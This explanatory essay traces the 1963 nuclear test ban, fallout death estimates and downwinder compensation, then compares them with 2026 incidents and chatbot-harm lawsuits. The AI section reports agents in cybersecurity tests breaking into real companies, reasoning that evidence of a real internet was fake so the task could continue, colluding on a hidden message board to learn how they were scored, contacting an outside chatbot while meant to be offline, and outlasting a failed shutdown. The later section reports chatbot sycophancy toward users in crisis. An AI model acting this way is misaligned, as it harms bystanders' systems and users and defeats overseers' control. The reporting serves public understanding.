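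The Joint Chiefs were probably more important than the campaign. Kennedy's advisers knew that the Chiefs' opposition could have defeated the treaty. The Chiefs announced their support on 12 August, on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better detection of foreign tests. They thought the treaty had some military disadvantages, because the Soviets seemed to be ahead in very large bombs, and they worried that it would make people in the West relax. But they thought these concerns were outweighed by the treaty's effect on relations between China and the Soviet Union and by its help in stabilising international politics.

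Kennedy accepted their conditions, and on 9 September, as the Senate began its debate, he agreed to reassure Congress that weapons development would continue. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* also quotes William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who called the ban "both safe and wise". In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Fulbright assured another senator that the treaty would not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, also helped Kennedy by speaking for the treaty, and Kennedy praised his speech on 12 September. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, reports that senators defeated the proposed reservations, which would have attached conditions to their consent.

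Fallout was part of the argument for approval until the end. In *The President's News Conference* (1963) of 12 September, Kennedy spoke again about "our children and children's children". Parents who had sent teeth to St. Louis or marched with Women Strike for Peace gave senators a reason to vote yes that had nothing to do with strategy. But most of the doubtful senators were worried about Soviet cheating and American strength, which Kennedy's promises addressed. Without any evidence about fallout, the treaty would have lost some popular support and perhaps a few Senate votes, but it is hard to see how it would have lost the fifteen needed to defeat it.

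## What the treaty stopped and what it left

None of the three countries that signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. Fallout dropped sharply within a few years. But all three kept testing underground into the 1990s, and the American public largely stopped protesting while the superpowers went on building new weapons.

### Less fallout and bigger underground tests

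About one-fifteenth as much strontium-90 fell on the northern hemisphere in 1967 as in 1963, according to UNSCEAR. Debris leaves the stratosphere within a year or two, and the three countries had stopped adding more. Strontium-90 in milk fell more slowly, because grass kept taking it up from the soil. The average person's yearly dose from fallout fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to about 0.005 by the end of the century.

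France and China slowed the decline in fallout a little by continuing to test in the atmosphere. After the treaty they carried out 63 of the 504 atmospheric explosions that UNSCEAR counts, with about 7% of the total energy. The ban still reduced fallout without them because the United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of it.

Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the moratorium took up almost three of the earlier years. But some of the later bombs had fifty times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers, 2021), an economist's study of deaths from the Nevada tests, reports that atmospheric tests in Nevada released just under one megaton from 1951 to 1958, while underground tests there released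 about 34 megatons from 1963 to 1992. Part of this increase occurred because the United States no longer exploded its biggest bombs in the open air over the Pacific, where Castle Bravo alone had released 15 megatons.

Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, wrote in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". "Disaster" is too harsh if it means the treaty caused the arms race, which the United States and the Soviet Union would have continued without it. The criticism is stronger if the treaty made people stop demanding further arms control.

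### The decline of protest

The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965, and the subject soon dropped off the list. Boyer also finds that magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions used to attract hundreds of delegates, disbanded in spring 1964 after only 25 turned up. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

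Boyer gives five reasons for the decline, two of them closely connected with the treaty. First, the treaty and later agreements made people feel that governments were dealing with the danger, and they were partly right, since relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Second, the end of atmospheric testing made nuclear weapons seem less real, because there were no new mushroom clouds to photograph and the missiles were out of sight in their silos.

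The other three had little to do with the treaty. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, spent the 1960s promoting nuclear power, and hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy distracted people from the bomb. Officials argued that large arsenals prevented war by making it suicidal. This reassured many people, and few outside a small circle of experts felt able to dispute it. Then the Vietnam War took up activists' time. In July 1966 SANE's board put disarmament and nuclear tests ninth on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the organisation dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

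SANE had also weakened itself before the treaty. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harbouring communists. SANE responded by barring them from membership, and Linus Pauling and several other directors resigned. Its student branch broke away.

The decline began before the major American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, so the war doesn't explain how it started. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already complaining that Americans had lost interest. He blamed the treaty, the calm after the Cuban crisis and the first signs of better relations with Moscow. Students for a Democratic Society, soon to be the leading radical student group, took the treaty as evidence that Kennedy's administration wanted to avoid nuclear war, and concentrated on other causes.

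The disappearance of fallout can explain only part of this. Most people who were worried in 1959 feared war, which did become less likely after 1963. Protest also revived in the early 1980s, when neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere for almost 20 years. People evidently did not need fallout to campaign against nuclear weapons, but they started again only when tension rose.

### How many Americans fallout harmed

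In 1983 Congress ordered a study of thyroid cancer from the Nevada tests, and the National Cancer Institute published its dose estimates in 1997. Its scientists estimated how much iodine-131 had fallen on each county, using old records from a national network of no more than 100 monitoring stations and a denser network near the test site. They filled the gaps with weather data and worked out how much of the iodine had reached people, mainly through milk. Multiplying these doses by the cancer risk per unit of dose gave 11,300 to 212,000 extra cases. Alvarez and Mangano report that a 1998 Senate investigation found the institute had mismanaged the study and withheld important findings for nearly five years.

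The usual central estimate of about 49,000 cases is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so the true number could be less than a quarter of that or more than four times as high. Most patients survive thyroid cancer. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) assumes that 5% die of it, which gives about 2,500 deaths.

In 2001 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Cancer Institute estimated that external radiation from fallout, mostly from debris on the ground, would cause 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. The estimate covers only tests between 1951 and 1962, in Nevada and elsewhere, and leaves out people in Alaska and Hawaii. IEER notes that most of these deaths would be due to tests outside the continental United States, such as Soviet tests and American tests in the Pacific.

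Some later accounts give a federal estimate other than 11,000 deaths. Alvarez and Mangano put it at 15,000, citing a 2002 newspaper article, and say it left out radiation from material people breathed in or swallowed. But IEER's summary of the federal report includes 550 deaths from leukaemia caused by such material. For external radiation, 11,000 is the better figure, and it also matches the estimate by Simon and colleagues of 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal. The 15,000 may be someone's attempt at a total. IEER's own total, which adds thyroid cancer and other internal doses, is about 17,000.

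The 550 leukaemia deaths are a surprisingly small part of this. Strontium-90 and leukaemia had dominated the public debate, but by these estimates radiation from the ground killed many more Americans, and iodine-131 caused many more cancers.

Keith Meyers, the economist who added up the Nevada yields, estimates a far higher death toll. The federal scientists multiplied doses by a risk drawn mainly from studies of atomic bomb survivors, whereas Meyers used death records from about 2,900 counties. For each county, he found the first year in which more than 303 nanocuries of iodine-131 fell per square metre. He then compared the change in the county's death rate after that year with the trend in counties that had not yet reached that level, adjusting for differences in weather, income, education and race.

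After a county passed the threshold, its annual death rate rose by an average of about 0.26 per 1,000 people, from a typical rate of about 10. Over ten years this comes to 359,600 deaths nationwide, including 80,900 from cancer. Meyers's other models give between 87,700 and 279,900 deaths. A 2017 version of the study gave between 395,000 and 695,000, so the results depend heavily on the model.

| Estimate | Fallout included | Harm counted | Number |
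|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute, 1997 | Iodine-131 from Nevada | Thyroid cancer cases | 11,300 to 212,000 |
| Federal report, 2001 | Nevada and worldwide, external radiation | Cancer deaths | 11,000 |
| IEER | Nevada and worldwide, external and internal radiation | Cancer deaths | About 17,000 |
| Meyers, 2021 | Nevada only | Deaths from all causes | 87,700 to 359,600 |

One advantage of Meyers's method is that it doesn't need the linear no-threshold model. It could also detect deaths from heart disease or other illnesses that the federal scientists did not count. Meyers also checked deaths from car accidents, which fallout should not affect, and found no significant increase.

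But the extra deaths don't follow the pattern expected from radiation. In Meyers's results, cancer deaths began to rise almost at once and declined after four or five years, though most tumours caused by radiation take ten years or more to appear. In two of his models, cancer death rates were lower than expected 16 to 20 years after the fallout, when radiation should have raised them.

The doses also seem too small to have caused that many deaths. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 80,900 cancer deaths would require an average dose of about 10 millisieverts among the 160 million Americans of the time. That is almost three times UNSCEAR's estimate of the average dose worldwide from all atmospheric tests. Some other difference between the counties probably explains most of the extra deaths, although it is hard to say what.

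Meyers also estimates that the treaty saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. He assumes that the 34 megatons exploded under Nevada after 1963, if exploded in the open air, would have killed as many people per kiloton as the earlier tests did. He acknowledges that the bombs would probably have been smaller and that the public might have stopped the tests anyway. If his death toll for the earlier tests is much too high, this estimate is too.

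If IEER's total of 17,000 deaths is about right, fallout killed roughly one in 10,000 of the Americans alive at the time, which supports both Libby's view that the risk to each person was small and Pauling's view that the total harm was large.

### Compensation without proof of cause

Doctors can't tell which cancers came from fallout, so Congress decided not to make patients prove that theirs did. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, people who lived downwind of the tests can get compensation by showing that they spent enough time in a listed area and later developed a listed cancer. The law lapsed in 2024. Congress renewed and expanded it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law enacted on 4 July 2025.

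The Justice Department's web page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014, since updated) lists the current terms. Downwinders receive a single payment of $100,000, or their survivors share it. The area covers all of Idaho, New Mexico and Utah and parts of Arizona and Nevada. To qualify, a person must have been there for one year between January 1951 and November 1962, or for all of July 1962. For New Mexico the period starts in 1944, so it includes the first nuclear test, in July 1945.

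By 17 November 2026 the government had received more than 67,000 claims under the renewed law, approved more than 14,000 and awarded over $1 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026). These totals also include uranium workers, people who took part in atmospheric tests, and people who lived near waste from the wartime bomb programme. The month before, nearly 50,000 claims were still undecided, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026).

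These rules spare patients a fight they would almost always lose, like the one the Japanese fishermen have had with their insurer. But most of the downwinders who receive money would probably have developed cancer without the tests. Someone in Iowa whose cancer did come from fallout gets nothing, because the law's downwind area does not include Iowa, Missouri, Vermont and other states where worldwide fallout was heavy.

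A bill introduced in August 2026 would close some of these gaps. It would extend coverage to Guam, Montana, Colorado and the rest of Arizona and Nevada, raise payments to $150,000 and allow claims until 2042 (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*). It would still leave out most of the country. The Marshallese come under separate arrangements, which the UN human rights office considers far from adequate.

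### The call to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, less than four months after Congress renewed the compensation law, President Trump ordered the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump wanted nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

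Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests, more than any other country, so its rivals would probably learn more from new ones than it would.

A year later the United States had not resumed explosive testing. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026), a reposted *Wall Street Journal* story, describes a plant under construction in Albuquerque that will use fusion to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. But relations between the nuclear powers had worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

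That month the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 inside a large underground chamber to muffle the blast. Albert Latter had worked out this method by 1959. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said Washington was looking for an excuse to test, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that American scientists had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to learn how to detect muffled tests.

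The Trump administration has since pressed China to agree that each country may visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

This debate is mainly about whether China is cheating, whether old warheads still work, and which country would gain most from new tests. Fallout plays little part in it. Any American test would have to be underground, because the United States still belongs to the 1963 treaty, so it would not normally contaminate milk with strontium-90. Congress still pays people for harm from earlier tests, but even the youngest downwinders who qualify are now in their sixties.

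## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models were working as AI agents, which take actions on computers instead of only producing text. As with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the testers had misjudged how far the effects could reach, and bystanders got no warning. The damage was far smaller, since the disclosures describe stolen and deleted data, not injuries. The companies still stopped some of their work for weeks, and European and American officials began asking questions.

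### The four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day they had found three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of what the models had written and done found nothing else as serious.

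All four incidents happened in the same kind of exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Companies use these exercises to learn how well a model can hack before they release it, so they switch off the safeguards that would normally make it stop. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment had an open connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had checked properly. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

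| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library for about an hour, then broke into a company that had installed it | 15 systems that ran the software, one of them at a security company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, copying data and deleting records | One company, including a database with several hundred rows of data |
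| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that it was real | One company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |

Anthropic contacted the first three organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

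### Why the models kept going

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and they had treated what they found as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view, mainly because of Mythos 5.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then argued that the internet must be fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs of a real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the rest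 of the run, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they favoured whatever conclusion let the task continue. It says its claims in July were too strong given that they were based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

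The two explanations are fairly compatible. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after correctly identifying its target as real. The research model stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the later part of its attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly judged that the setting was fake. They do suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless and that Anthropic has reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

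### Similar events elsewhere

The OpenAI incident was more serious in one respect, because the models had to break out of a supposedly sealed environment. They then got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a contractor from another research group investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents coordinating it over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They were apparently trying to find out how the test was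 scoring them.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also used the open connection in Irregular's tests to attack a real website, again because the site shared its name with a fictional target. The same post described an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools. The institute found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

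In September, Australian authorities learned that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics website in June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. It also confirmed that agents had used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.

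### The companies' pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company was also adding automated monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

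In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September for help with a question. TechSpot reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI said it would resume only after checking its fixes and trying to break through its own defences, and that it would retrain the model from scratch.

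During that pause OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI argued the same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

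Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the outside tests have resumed under stricter conditions. Partners must check that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run as it happens.

After Bravo, the AEC made the danger area ten times larger and continued the test series. The AI companies changed how they worked more than the AEC did, but most of their changes are about containment. By late October OpenAI was cutting off internet access during its most advanced training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*), and by November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a little like moving nuclear tests underground,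 which kept the debris away from bystanders and let the weapons programmes continue. The comparison no longer applies when a company releases its model, because the model then works on the open internet by design. Containment can also fail, as it did at OpenAI in July and again in September.

### The official inquiries

The European Commission has taken the strongest public action. In October its AI Office sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

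By 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report cited by *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Act may not cover the stage of development at which the models broke into outside systems.

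The U.S. Senate has begun investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to TechSpot. The investigation has no close parallel in 1954, when the government would have had to investigate its own Atomic Energy Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and officials who don't build AI models can demand their records.

### Who revealed the incidents

The world learned about Bravo's victims in spite of the AEC, because the Lucky Dragon sailed home, a marine wrote letters about the islanders, and newspapers reported the story. In 2026, by contrast, the AI companies revealed most of the incidents themselves, and OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's.

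Some analysts suspected a sales motive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one who joked that Anthropic was boasting of having hacked more companies than OpenAI. A company that sells powerful models may well benefit from stories about their power, but Anthropic's September report is poor advertising. In it, the company admits that its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, and that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's false reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

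A bigger weakness is that the public depended on the companies to disclose the incidents. Radiation burns are hard to overlook, and the Japanese public knew about the fishermen 15 days after the explosion. Anthropic's January incident stayed unknown for about seven months, and Australia learned about the Medicare website after about three months. Outsiders have made a few discoveries. The British institute noticed unusual data transfers in its tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September, and the department found no sign of damage.

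### Who could check

Japanese chemists could study Bravo's ash without the AEC's permission because they had some in their own laboratory. The best evidence about the AI incidents, however, is on the AI companies' computers. The victims' records show what happened to their systems, but can't show what instructions the model received or how it reasoned.

OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside investigators, which the AEC would not do. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI without pay. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR staff got employee-level access to internal systems, and Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raised questions about how independent such oversight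 is. The access also depends on the company's consent.

Even with full access, investigators could not assume that the OpenAI transcripts were genuine because, according to noze, 7% of those they examined were spoofed. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation of that run, but they can't search the other 481 million transcripts for incidents Anthropic might have missed.

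### Whether anyone was hurt, and whether people could picture it

The cause is easy to identify in these cases, as it was for radiation sickness. Anthropic could match particular runs to particular break-ins, so nobody needs statistics to show that its models caused them. But the Lucky Dragon's crew were visibly ill and one of them died, whereas the known losses in 2026 are passwords, copied data and deleted records. The organisations can repair much of that damage.

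The harm is also hard to picture. Newspapers could photograph the fishermen in hospital and print their names, whereas Anthropic has kept its victims anonymous to protect them. Fallout then reached ordinary Japanese households through the fish they ate. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is probably the Medicare website, because nearly every Australian has a Medicare record, but the agent apparently saw only statistics. The agents' behaviour is easier to picture. Hundreds of agents plotting on a secret message board sounds like a film, and people don't need to understand computer security to find it alarming. Sceptics can reply, though, that the testers had told the models to hack something.

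It is unclear whether the disclosures changed public opinion. Only polls that asked the same question before 21 July and again in the autumn could show a change, and those would also reflect everything else people heard about AI in between. A lack of change by December wouldn't mean much either, since a year after Bravo most Americans still couldn't explain what fallout was and wanted the hydrogen bomb tests to continue.

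## Harm to chatbot users and the measurement of AI's effects

AI's closest counterparts to the crew of the Lucky Dragon are the people whose families are suing OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT. Their names, ages and photographs are public, and several were children, whereas most of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 have not been publicly named. Campaigners against fallout also had evidence from strontium-90, which chemists could measure in anyone's bones, but nobody has yet found a measure that works as well for AI.

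### The families' lawsuits

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, killed himself in 2025 at age 16. On 26 August his family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that OpenAI blocked users who were looking for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

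Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had killed themselves. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them).

Some of the cases involve violence against other people. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing over a school shooting there in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and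 planning" but never told the authorities.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October 2026. His father, Charbel, says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. He told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April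 2025. In a private suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped people plan violence or suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of making the chatbot imitate human emotion to make users depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

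The states chose a charge that is easier to prove than the families' claims. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people, without proving that its product caused a particular death. The AEC was also most vulnerable to the charge of misleading people, because it had told the public there was no danger.

Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Meta cases ended in August 2026, with the states winning an $18 billion settlement and new protections for teenagers.

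The attorneys general also cited the AI agents that had escaped from tests. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes how Florida had already asked in September for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. A judge who granted all these requests would be regulating AI development because of harm to children.

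OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so to learn, find information or get things done. An average reveals little about the heaviest users, just as average fallout exposure revealed little about the girl in Utah who drank goat's milk. The Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) points out that all the states' examples may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of that version's protections didn't work.

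### What the courts and legislators have done

In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge. The lawyers' request to combine the cases had described five deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit by Soelberg's estate and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. Another federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

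The most important ruling came in a case against another company, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of them. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product in a 2025 ruling. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a company that only publishes speech has much stronger protection. The case was a good chance to test causation before a jury, but Character.AI and its partner Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

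The boy's mother also campaigned for a California law, SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The Lucky Dragon's crew got compensation within a year, but the tests took more than nine years to move underground. The chatbot deaths have changed the law quickly by comparison, though the change is much smaller, because SB 243 regulates how one kind of product behaves and does not restrict AI development.

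### Whether a chatbot caused a death

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that a full reading of Adam's conversations showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

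Doctors argued similarly over the death of Aikichi Kuboyama, the Lucky Dragon's radio operator. The Raines' case is harder, because Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, whereas Kuboyama was in hospital only because of the fallout. Both sides can also cite ChatGPT's more than 100 warnings, either as evidence that it repeatedly urged Adam to get help or as evidence that it repeatedly detected he was in danger and still continued the conversation.

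The evidence in these cases is unusually detailed, because lawyers can read every word that ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine. Nobody had a comparable record of how strontium-90 behaved in a child's bones. The transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged him or failed him, but not what he would have done without it. California juries don't need certainty about this, since a company can be liable if its product was a substantial factor in a death, even if the person was already ill. That standard may be enough to decide individual cases, but even a large number of verdicts would not establish how many people chatbots harm, or whether they save others who had nobody else to talk to.

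### What made strontium-90 such good evidence

Almost all strontium-90 came from nuclear weapons, so any found in a child's tooth had only one plausible source, and any good laboratory could measure it. But the St. Louis tooth survey measured only the children's exposure to strontium-90, not whether it harmed them.

More than a billion people use AI, so exposure is easy to establish, but most of them choose to use it and get something in return. A survey comparable to the one that measured strontium-90 in children's teeth would have to find a change in people that comes from AI and little else. Three sets of figures might show such a change.

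### Users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that 0.07% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. As with Libby and Pauling in 1957, one side can accurately cite the small percentages and the other the large totals.

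The figures measure how many users are in distress, but many of them would be in distress anyway. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each crisis lasted five or six weeks, about 0.15% of adults would be in one in any given week, the same share that OpenAI found. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows how long the average crisis lasts or how many people would tell a chatbot about it. Still, it shows that OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT doing no harm or with it seriously harming a minority of users.

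Rare conditions are also hard to count with automatic detectors. Suppose 560,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its results considerably.

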